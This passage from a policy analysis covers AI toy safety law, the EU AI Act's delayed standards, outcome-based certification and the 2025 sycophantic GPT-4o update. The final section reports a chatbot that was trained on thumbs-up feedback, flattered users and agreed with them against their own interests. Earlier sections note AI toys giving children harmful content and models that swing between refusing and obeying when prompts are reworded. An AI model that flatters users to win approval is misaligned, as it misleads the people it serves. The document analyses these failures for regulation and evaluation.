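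The study observed fourteen children meeting one toy for the first time, so it cannot show how often such mistakes happen or whether they do lasting harm. The researchers kept it small so that they could watch closely, and they focused on disadvantaged areas. Some children hugged and kissed the toy, but Goodacre warned that this might just reflect a vivid imagination. The study's funding was independent of the toy industry. A children's charity commissioned it, and the KPMG Foundation and Ethos Foundation paid for it.

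It also found that most of the parents and educators thought the toys could help children learn to communicate. But 69% of the early-years practitioners surveyed said their sector needed more guidance, and nearly half did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children.

### What toy standards cover

Toy makers in Britain and the EU can consult many safety standards. The main European series, EN 71, has parts on mechanical properties, flammability and chemicals, and a separate standard covers electric toys. These standards include tests for whether a teddy bear's eyes come off, how fast its fur burns and whether its battery overheats. EN 71 also limits how loud a toy can be, but it has no test of what the toy says.

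The law behind the standards is broader and includes a general safety duty. Under Britain's *Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011* (2025), as the government's guidance explains them, toys must not jeopardise anyone's safety or health in intended or foreseeable use, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". The regulations also set particular requirements for six kinds of hazard: physical and mechanical, flammability, chemical, electrical, hygiene and radioactivity. These requirements don't cover what a toy says, so a talking bear can meet all of them and still tell a four-year-old where the knives are.

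Before sale, the maker must carry out a safety assessment and then show that the toy conforms. It may certify its own toy only if it has followed recognised standards that cover every relevant safety requirement. If those standards are missing, incomplete or only partly followed, it must send the toy to an outside body for assessment. A maker may also decide that an unusual toy needs outside assessment.

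How an AI toy is assessed depends on whether its conversation counts as a safety matter. If it does, the standards don't cover a relevant requirement, and the maker has to use an outside body. If it doesn't, the maker can follow EN 71 and the electrical standard, sign the declaration itself and put the toy on sale. The maker is the first to decide which case applies, and signing its own declaration is a good deal cheaper than using an outside body.

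The stricter reading seems better, because the general requirement covers any foreseeable use and talking is the main use of a talking toy. A maker can no longer plausibly call bad replies unforeseeable. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit argues in *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* that these models are known to drift into harmful content, so their unpredictability is itself foreseeable. But an outside assessor would still have no agreed test to apply. It could check whether the maker's safety assessment dealt with conversation at all, but would then have to judge for itself whether the toy was safe enough.

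In the United States, an independent laboratory must test toys for children aged 12 and under against a mandatory standard based on ASTM F963, which an industry-led committee writes. The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, said in NPR's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) that responsible companies meet more than 100 federal safety standards and tests, including the children's online privacy law. That law restricts the data that companies may collect from a child, and ASTM F963, like the European standard EN 71, deals with physical hazards, so neither sets a test for conversation.

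### What a speech standard could test

Part of the missing standard would not be hard to write. Testers already know to ask about sex, knives, matches, medicines and self-harm. A standards committee could turn these subjects into a fixed set of test conversations, some an hour long, and set a maximum failure rate. The American lighter test works much the same way.

Testing would require many conversations. By the rule of three, 3,000 test conversations without a failure show only that the toy probably fails in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If 10,000 children each talk to the toy twice a day, up to 20 conversations a day could still go wrong. Lowering that limit to one every five days would take 300,000 test conversations without a failure. A company would need software to play the child and grade the replies, and the reliability of the results would depend on how well the software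 imitated children. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the language model.

Such a standard would probably have caught the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny. It would have helped much less with Gabbo's reply to the sad child, because testing such a reply requires judging whether it suits the child's feelings. People who work with children may disagree about the right answer, and the toy must first recognize the child's words correctly.

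Other failures are hard to anticipate at all. A committee writing a toy standard in 2024 would have been unlikely to cover political topics such as Taiwan. Yet Santa Clara University's *Bunnies That Switch Voices, Sunflowers That Claim to Be Cacti* reports that in NBC News tests, a cheap plush toy sometimes indicated that it was programmed to reflect Chinese political positions. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, recounts another NBC test in which a plush cat described historical atrocities in graphic detail.

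A recognised standard could even make hazards like these worse if parents and retailers took a pass to mean that the toy was safe in general. The legal presumption of conformity would cover only the subjects tested.

### Physical and psychological harm

The American government has decided not to regulate most of this. In January 2026 three senators asked the CPSC what independent testing AI toys go through and whether the agency needed more powers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. The agency's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, set out its position on 16 February. In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, Feldman (2026) said that the CPSC protects people from physical injury and is "not a content regulator". In his view, it has neither the authority nor the expertise to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm.

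The agency has a decent legal case for not regulating what toys say. Congress created it to deal with injuries, and courts have become less willing to let agencies stretch old statutes to cover new problems. Federal rules on what a toy may say would probably also face a free-speech challenge.

But limiting the question to physical injury does not settle it, because a child who follows a toy's instructions for lighting a match may get burned. Feldman also excluded physical harm unless a product's "physical characteristics or operation" proximately cause it, which in law means directly enough to be responsible. One could argue that the match causes the burn, or that talking is how a talking toy operates and the burn is a foreseeable result. The CPSC took a broad view of foreseeable behaviour in the Leachco case, which it has since dropped.

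Feldman said that the agency had found no evidence of AI toys causing real-world injuries to children, and reminded manufacturers of their duty under section 15(b) to report any. This is some reassurance about physical harm, but the agency's data are unlikely to reveal a link between what a toy says and an injury. Its injury statistics come largely from hospital emergency departments, where a doctor treating a burn has little reason to ask what the child's toy said. These statistics are also no use for detecting loneliness or confusion about what friendship is.

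The CPSC is looking to industry to write standards, but only ones "consistent with our statutory construction". Read literally, that limits them to physical injury, which would leave the same gap. The ASTM committee could go further, but toy companies would have to volunteer for tests that some of their products would fail. Fisher-Price's part in the inclined sleeper standard is not an encouraging precedent.

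EU law covers a wider range of harm. The General Product Safety Regulation applies to any risks of a toy that toy law leaves out, and the European Commission reads it as covering mental health. An authority could therefore act against a toy that distressed children without first finding an injured child. Article 6 of the regulation also refers to learning functions, which for an AI toy should mean assessing what happens when the toy stores conversations and uses them later, or when the model behind it changes.

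Article 6 only lists things to consider. It sets no limit on how often a toy may misinterpret a child's sadness, and a manufacturer could discuss learning functions carefully in its risk file and still sell the toy.

The EU's new toy law, Regulation 2025/2509, is more specific. According to *UK government calls for evidence over toy safety reforms* (2026), a note by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, makers will have to assess connected and AI toys with regard to children's specific vulnerabilities, which could include their mental health. The law entered into force on 1 January 2026, but makers do not have to comply in full until August 2030. The AI Act has a separate timetable for AI in products. The toy law gives standards committees a legal reason to write tests for conversation and a date to aim for.

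### Britain's existing powers

The British government is still gathering evidence. It asked for views on toy safety between July and 6 October 2026, including on risks from AI and on whether to follow the EU's law, which will apply in Northern Ireland in any case. Its wider consultation on product safety, which closed in June, proposed adding AI risks to what a general safety assessment must consider. That would bring British law close to Article 6, with the same weakness. The Office for Product Safety and Standards has commissioned research on AI in consumer products since 2021, but OPSS (2025) describes the latest study as desk research, so it did not test any toys.

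In a letter delivered to Downing Street on 20 November 2026, 52 MPs and peers asked the Business Secretary to use existing government powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys are proven safe.

A recording of a toddler's toy making sexual remarks ought to be enough for an officer to suspend sales of that toy during tests. Withdrawing it permanently is harder, because British law, unlike the European Commission's guidelines, does not explicitly include mental health in safety, and an authority that gets this wrong may have to compensate the seller. The proposed power to impose temporary restrictions would suit such a case well, but it is not yet law.

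The letter goes much further and calls for the whole category to be taken off sale. Evidence against particular toys does not justify that by itself, because PIRG's results varied widely between products. A suspension notice for the Alilo bunny would not be a reason to suspend Kumma. The case for taking all of them off sale has to be that there is no accepted way to tell the good ones from the bad. The same argument persuaded lawmakers in two American states.

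### Temporary bans in California and New York

California's governor signed the first such ban, SB 867, on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the text. From 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031, nobody may make or sell a toy that includes a "companion chatbot". The law defines a toy as a physical product for use in play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The law exempts ordinary voice-controlled speakers and video game characters that can talk only about the game. Parents may keep toys they already own.

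New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, starting on 22 February 2027. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) quotes the governor as saying that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas". Sellers face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (*Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*, 2026). Both bans begin after the Christmas shopping season.

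Under these laws, an inspector has to establish only that a toy contains the prohibited kind of chatbot, which is much easier than proving that a conversation was dangerous. But California's definition concerns relationships, while many of the worst test results concerned content. The ban might not cover a toy that lists places to find knives if it stores nothing about the child between conversations, yet it probably covers a harmless robot that stores the child's name and favourite story.

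Supporters see the ban as a way to gain time. In his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, says that California already protects children from toxic substances and choking hazards and needs a pause to update its laws. Ted Lempert of Children Now, which sponsored the bill, wants safety standards settled before the toys reach children. The State Senate passed the bill unanimously, and the Assembly passed it 74 to 1.

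The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, opposed the bill in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). It argued that the ban would deny children useful technology and might also cover tutoring tools. Its testimony was on a March draft that applied to everyone under 18. Legislators later lowered the age to 16, which addresses only part of the objection.

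Its better argument is that a manufacturer gains nothing in California by making a safer AI toy if even safe ones are illegal. The makers of Kumma and the Miko 3 improved their toys under pressure from critical reports, while they could still sell them. Makers can still sell in most other states, so some of that pressure will remain, but it would weaken if more states followed California. A Pennsylvania bill has proposed a three-year ban.

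The foundation also pointed out that California normally identifies specific hazards, sets standards for them and holds manufacturers to them, and said the state should do the same for AI toys. That approach would work for conversations about knives and sex, but it would not help much in the case of the sad three-year-old.

SB 867 bans the toys and then repeals the ban, without instructing any agency to write a standard in between. Four years is a short time to write one, and the American standards for lighters and inclined sleepers both took longer. If no standard is ready by 2031, legislators will have to extend the ban or let the toys back on sale with no better test than exists today. The EU's August 2030 date may help, because European committees could by then have produced something for California to borrow.

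For toddlers, the case for waiting still looks stronger. Nobody has shown that a three-year-old gains much from a talking toy, ordinary toys are plentiful, and the children in the Cambridge study were too young to understand what they were talking to. The case is weaker for a 15-year-old, who can use a general chatbot on a phone anyway and might learn something from an educational robot. This difference makes New York's age limit easier to defend than California's.

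### Removals without recalls

No product safety authority appears to have recalled an AI toy because of what it said, although campaigners had requested such a recall by November 2025 in an open letter, *Urgent request for product recall of AI toys* (2025). Authorities do recall robot toys for physical hazards. In *CHE-US Recalls Magnetic Robot Toys Due to Risk of Serious Injury*, the CPSC announced refunds for a set that violated the mandatory toy standard because children could swallow its magnets. Because the standard has a rule about magnets, the agency did not need to argue that they were dangerous.

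Private companies have done more to get talking toys off the market. OpenAI cut off FoloToy in 2025. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts sent a letter asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. By early December, Amazon had removed most of the chatbot toys aimed at children, and it now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys. It will also stop selling them in California when the ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. Walmart says it blocks AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements. eBay had not followed Amazon, according to Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter.

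Amazon can act faster than a regulator because it does not have to prove that a toy is dangerous. Its approval scheme is the closest thing these toys have to an outside safety check before sale, but Fairplay complains that it is unclear how Amazon will decide which toys to approve. The removals included toys from both Alilo and Miko, which suggests that Amazon was targeting the category rather than judging each toy on its test results. Sellers may also try to evade the rules. The coalition found listings that promoted toys for three-year-olds but gave their age range as 16 to 18.

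Removing a listing does not affect the toys families already own. Those toys could be easier to recall than the Rock 'n Play was, because a toy that relies on an internet service stops chatting when the company switches the service off, leaving the child with an ordinary stuffed animal. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to warn families who had bought the toys and to offer refunds. The replies that Daily Voice quotes from the two companies mention neither warnings nor refunds.

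## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules and the wait for standards

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies the product safety method to AI much more widely than the EU's new toy law, which covers a single type of product. It sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems and relies on recognised standards for the details of how to meet them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply two years later. The standards were not ready in time, so in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements, by 16 months for some systems and by a year for others.

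### Which systems are high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by intended purpose, the use the maker intends for them. It calls the maker the "provider" and the company or public body that uses the system the "deployer". A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing people's credit and sorting emergency calls. It can also be high-risk because it is a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law for that product requires an outside assessment.

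The same language model can therefore be high-risk in one product and not in another. A company that builds it into software for ranking job applicants has to meet the requirements, but a company that uses it to suggest recipes does not. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A provider whose system has a listed use can also conclude that the system poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons and register the system.

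The 2026 amendments narrowed the second category. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. As in toy law, this raises the question of whether a bad conversation with a talking teddy bear is a safety failure. Cars are on a separate list of products, to which the requirements apply only through each sector's own laws. The amendments moved machinery to that list too.

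### From requirements to monitoring

Articles 8 to 15 require the provider to manage risks, use suitable data for training and testing, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, give deployers clear instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no figures. Article 17 adds a quality management system, which means documented procedures for designing, testing and maintaining the product.

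Article 40 gives a provider that follows a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity. Under Article 43, providers of most systems on the Annex III list assess conformity themselves, without an outside body. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have applied recognised standards or official specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. AI in products follows the conformity assessment procedure for the product.

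When a standard is missing, a toy maker must therefore use an outside assessor, while a provider of hiring software can still certify its own product, with less guidance on what to check. The Commission can later require outside assessment for more of the listed uses.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and studies evidence about how its system performs after sale. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan, but the amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027.

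### What Article 9 covers

The search for hazards comes under Article 9, on risk management. In the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provider must repeat four steps throughout the system's life:

1. Identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
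3. Evaluate other risks that post-market monitoring reveals.
4. Adopt measures to address the risks from the first step.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. The company knows that such software can favour men if it was trained on data from a firm that mostly hired men. It can also foresee that a busy manager will reject everyone below 50th place without reading their applications. But it does not expect the software to mark down CVs written in a particular word processor. The software does this because few of the successful applicants in its training data happened to use that program.

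The third step is meant for surprises like this, and it improves on a one-off check before sale. But it works only if the monitoring data reveal the pattern. Applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so employers may turn down thousands of people before anybody notices.

Whether the provider should have found the problem earlier depends on the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". Britain's 1974 workplace law explicitly requires equipment makers to do research to discover risks, but Article 9 has no such wording. It requires testing to choose the right safety measures and to check that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, but not specifically to look for new hazards. A regulator could still argue that any risk a competent test would have revealed was reasonably foreseeable. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a provider would benefit from not looking. But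 the Article doesn't specify how much testing is enough, which a standard would normally do.

The fourth step requires measures only for risks identified in the first step, which covers intended use. On a literal reading, the provider must therefore evaluate foreseeable misuse but need not do anything about it. But a later paragraph calls for reducing the risks identified under all the steps, and a court would probably rely on that.

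Article 9(3) is more troubling because it limits the whole Article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This is sensible when the deployer controls the risk, as when an employer understaffs its hiring team. But read literally, it also excludes any risk that nobody knows how to reduce, even though a severe risk of that kind may be the best reason not to sell the system.

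The remaining risks must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who judges, so in practice the provider does so first, as under general product safety law. The provider must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" that it chooses beforehand, such as a maximum error rate.

### How the standards fell behind

On 22 May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, to draft AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act was published more than a year later, so their experts began work before they had the final text.

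The first deadline was April 2025. The committee missed it, and a new request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the rules were due to apply. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national governments by the committee's secretariat, explained that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. In September 2025, the secretariat expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of 2026.

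In October 2025 the two bodies adopted a shortened procedure, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups could still comment, and each draft would go to a public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the two bodies would skip the usual formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

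Under the shortcut, a standard could give companies legal protection while criticisms from its own drafters remained unanswered. The shortcut also gives a small group more influence over the text, which was already a sensitive subject. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the organisation objected that the standards bodies do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and that the Commission had not ensured balanced representation.

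The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). But she wanted the process to be more open, judging by the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Rock 'n Play is a good argument for openness, since nobody could later find a written reason for the sleeping angle its standard allowed.

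### The first standard

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the AI standards to appear. The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025 (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*). A formal vote on it closed on 11 June 2026 (catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*), so it apparently did not need the shortcut. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication at the end of July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

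An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the European Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, so a provider that follows it can claim to have a proper quality management system. The provider gains no presumption that its hiring software is accurate or that it found the right risks. Those subjects depend on the other standards.

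### Why legislators postponed the rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules apply six or twelve months, depending on the type of system, after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the Council and the Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the dates at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules would have started to apply.

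Legislators postponed the AI rules even though harmonised standards are voluntary and the general safety duty applies to consumer products without them. They wrote in the preamble that late standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. They did not claim that the rules were impossible to follow without standards.

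Besides raising costs, the lack of standards could have limited how some companies certified their products. Without a standard, the provider of a face recognition system would have needed assessment by a notified body, and member states were late in setting up the arrangements for this. A manufacturer that normally certifies its own products could have lost that option, because self-certification also requires it to apply recognised standards, or official specifications, that cover all the AI requirements.

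Without a standard, a toaster maker and an inspector who disagrees with it can both rely on decades of electrical engineering, but a provider of hiring software has little accepted practice to show what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that without standards every provider would have to devise its own way to prove compliance, and every assessor would have to evaluate evidence that is hard to compare with other providers' evidence.

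This justifies delaying some duties, but probably not all of them. Just as officials could act against dangerous e-bike batteries without a battery standard, they do not need an AI standard to see that a provider has kept no logs or done no risk assessment. Legislators could have started with simple duties like these and postponed the ones that need measurements.

The delay will also have effects after the new dates, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of it. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the requirements for years. Most learning systems change often, which should limit the exemption. But the exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid major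 redesigns, including ones that would make the system safer.

Fixed dates at least prevent a slow standards committee from determining when a law starts to apply. But if the remaining standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice at the end of 2027.

### Why AI is hard to standardise

A standard is useful only if two competent laboratories that follow it get about the same result. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this is difficult with AI because many systems have some randomness built in, so the same question can produce different answers. A laboratory can switch off much of the randomness, but then it is no longer testing the system that customers use.

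They suggest that a standard should require stable measurements rather than identical outputs. Suppose a medical chatbot correctly answers 931 of a laboratory's 1,000 test questions on Monday and 924 on Tuesday. The standard would have to state whether a difference of seven is acceptable and how many times to repeat the test. This problem can be solved, but solving it makes testing slower and more expensive.

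A system's dependence on data is harder to deal with, because the provider may have bought the data it learned from or downloaded it with poor documentation. Data is a major source of errors, so a rule should cover it, but requiring providers to control it completely would exclude many legitimate products.

The measurements are also immature. A system can do well on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, because it has picked up superficial patterns, and then do badly when the questions change slightly. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite a finding that small changes in wording or formatting made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time. The same model could therefore pass or fail a laboratory's test depending on how the laboratory words or formats the questions.

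Another problem is that standards covering all AI cannot set a single error rate for every use. A system that misses one case in 50 is tolerable for moderating an online forum but not for detecting tumours. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards describe methods and records, while separate standards for each sector set the limits. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request standards that combine the AI requirements with those of existing product laws, which could become a step in that direction. But this division means that the general standards, which come first, will contain few of the numerical limits that determine whether a system is good enough.

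### Processes or results

Levy and Perl complain that current AI standards are "almost exclusively process-based", and EN 18286 fits that description. A company can have excellent procedures, complete records and a well-run complaints system, and still sell software that ranks good applicants last.

Process standards still have some value. Someone who must write down how a system could fail will think of failures they would otherwise have missed. Fisher-Price might have researched sleeping angles if a standard had required it to resolve its safety committee's concerns before launch. For cases where nobody knows the right limit, Bisconti and Galisai also propose processes such as releasing a system to a few users first and watching for harm. But an inspector can confirm that a company followed the steps without learning how often its system goes wrong.

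### A public limit on failures

Levy and Perl propose an outcome-based alternative with two stages. First, a public authority decides, after open debate, how often a system may fail and under what conditions it has to work. The provider then has to prove statistically that its system stays within the limit. Article 9 allows the company that runs the tests to choose the pass mark too, and separating the stages prevents this. The authority or an outside assessor could repeat the test without seeing inside the model, and the provider would have to repeat it after each major update.

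Their model is aviation, where engineers design critical functions to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. They also compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which implies that society accepts some deaths in return for faster travel.

The statistical tool they recommend, RoMA, was designed for systems that classify things, such as a car's pedestrian detector. It takes a picture the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, it records the confidence score the system gave its most likely wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to those scores and uses it to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin for error.

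This example uses invented figures to show how certification would work. Suppose a provider has a system that sorts emergency calls, which is one of the Act's listed uses, and the authority decides that it may miss no more than 1% of life-threatening calls. The provider tests three types of call and weights each result by how common that type is in the city where it will sell the system.

| Type of call | Calls missed | Share in first city | Contribution | Share in second city | Contribution |
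|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5% | 80% | 0.40% | 65% | 0.325% |
| Noisy background | 1% | 15% | 0.15% | 15% | 0.15% |
| Caller using a second language | 4% | 5% | 0.20% | 20% | 0.80% |
| **Total** | | | **0.75%** | | **1.275%** |

In the first city, the system misses 0.75% of calls, which is below the limit. But this figure comes from a sample, so the provider must show that the true rate is unlikely to be above 1%. Levy and Perl use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of test calls, n, needed for a margin of error t and a probability α of being wrong:

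n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

The provider has a margin of 0.25 percentage points, so t is 0.0025. If the authority accepts a 1% chance of a wrong certificate, n = 4.605 / (2 × 0.0025²), or about 368,000 calls. Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. A method better suited to rare failures would need fewer than 10,000.

The choice of method matters even more when the limit is strict. Levy and Perl adopt the aviation limit of one in a billion in their case study of a car's emergency brakes. With Hoeffding's inequality and the same 1% chance of error, a developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures even if the system never failed. At a million pictures a second, the test would take 73,000 years. The reasoning behind the rule of three reduces this to 4.6 billion pictures without a failure. A computer could process these in an afternoon, but somebody would first have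 to obtain that many realistic pictures. Somebody would also have to convert between units, because the aviation limit is per hour and the test measures failures per picture. The case study describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate for a real braking system.

RoMA's estimates are good by ordinary standards. In one check, it estimated that a language model handled 94.44% of altered inputs correctly, when the true figure was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. The bell curve often doesn't fit language models when the alterations are typing errors, and when it doesn't fit, the method gives no formal guarantee.

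### When the pattern of use is unknown

The emergency call system passes in the first city but fails in the second with the same software, because more callers there use a second language and the system understands them less well. Such a certificate is valid only for the pattern of use the provider assumed.

This objection is manageable for emergency calls because cities keep recordings. The provider can use them to measure the mix of calls before each sale, and can test again when the mix changes. The average also doesn't show that the system misses eight times as many calls from second-language speakers as clear calls, but an authority could fix this by setting a limit for each group.

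A type of call that is not in the table is harder to allow for. Phones and watches can now call for help automatically when they detect a crash. If these made up 2% of life-threatening calls and the system missed 30% of them because nobody was speaking, they would add 0.6 percentage points to the failure rate and take even the first city over the limit. The original test would have given no warning of this. Levy and Perl accept that their certificate does not apply to conditions outside the tested range. They suggest software that detects such conditions and switches to a safe fallback, such as passing the call to a human operator. That would help if the software recognised that the new type of call was outside the tested range.

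For a system with one job and good records of its use, a public failure limit would clearly improve on thresholds the provider chooses for itself. It would be far less useful for a general chatbot, because nobody could fill in the "share" column for everything people ask, and for many of the rows nobody has yet decided what counts as a failure.

### Approving changes in advance

Updates create a similar difficulty for conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. If every retraining counted as one, providers would either update rarely or spend much of their time on paperwork. The Act therefore exempts changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. Its definition of a substantial modification also excludes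 other changes the provider planned at that stage.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed version. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and in December 2024 the FDA finalised guidance on these plans for devices that use AI. A plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps the same intended use.

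Suppose a company sells software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It expects clinics to buy new cameras, so its plan allows it to retrain the software on pictures from those cameras. Before each release, it must test the new version on 5,000 pictures kept out of the training data. The new version has to find at least 90% of the cases and do no worse than the old one for any age group. If it fails, the clinics keep the old version.

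This arrangement is sensible because the company and the regulator agree on the test before anyone has a commercial interest in a particular result. The two systems differ mainly in who does the checking. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas for most uses on the EU's list, the provider does the first assessment itself and so also approves its own future changes.

Neither system lets a company add a new use through a plan written in advance. If the eye software starts to estimate the risk of a stroke, it needs a new assessment. A plan also helps little when someone else makes the change. A company that builds its product on another developer's language model may get only a few weeks' notice that the developer is withdrawing the version it uses, and it can't have described the replacement's behaviour in a plan it wrote two years earlier.

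The more serious limit is that planned changes can have unplanned effects. Waymo could easily have listed "better prediction of other road users" in a change plan and tested each new version for collisions and hard braking. The August 2025 release might well have passed those tests, and the cars would still have driven past stopped school buses. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance, so an unexpected effect like this could fall outside the exemption and require a new assessment. But the provider would first have to notice the effect, and the tests in its plan would cover only effects it had expected.

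## The sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025 and the law on chatbot harm

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered people and agreed with them against their own interests. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, which was the update's worst effect. OpenAI withdrew the update within days without an order from any regulator, and in most countries it is hard to say which regulator could have issued one.

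### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, gives a fuller explanation.

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure things like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The chatbot's behavior depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

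The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

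A simplified example with invented scores shows how this can happen. A man asks whether he should quit his job to sell candles. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours whichever reply has the higher weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on thumbs signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
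| 10% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If the weight starts at 10%, adding 15 percentage points looks harmless, and so does a second increase of the same size when engineers test it separately. Together they raise the weight to 40%, which is enough to make the flattering reply score higher. Real training uses many more signals, and memory and newer data don't work by shifting a weight, but OpenAI's changes had also looked beneficial individually.

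### What the release checks missed

The update did well on most of OpenAI's checks. Its results on fixed sets of test questions were generally good, and the small number of users who then tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that training had used as a reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would likely do well on it.

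Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

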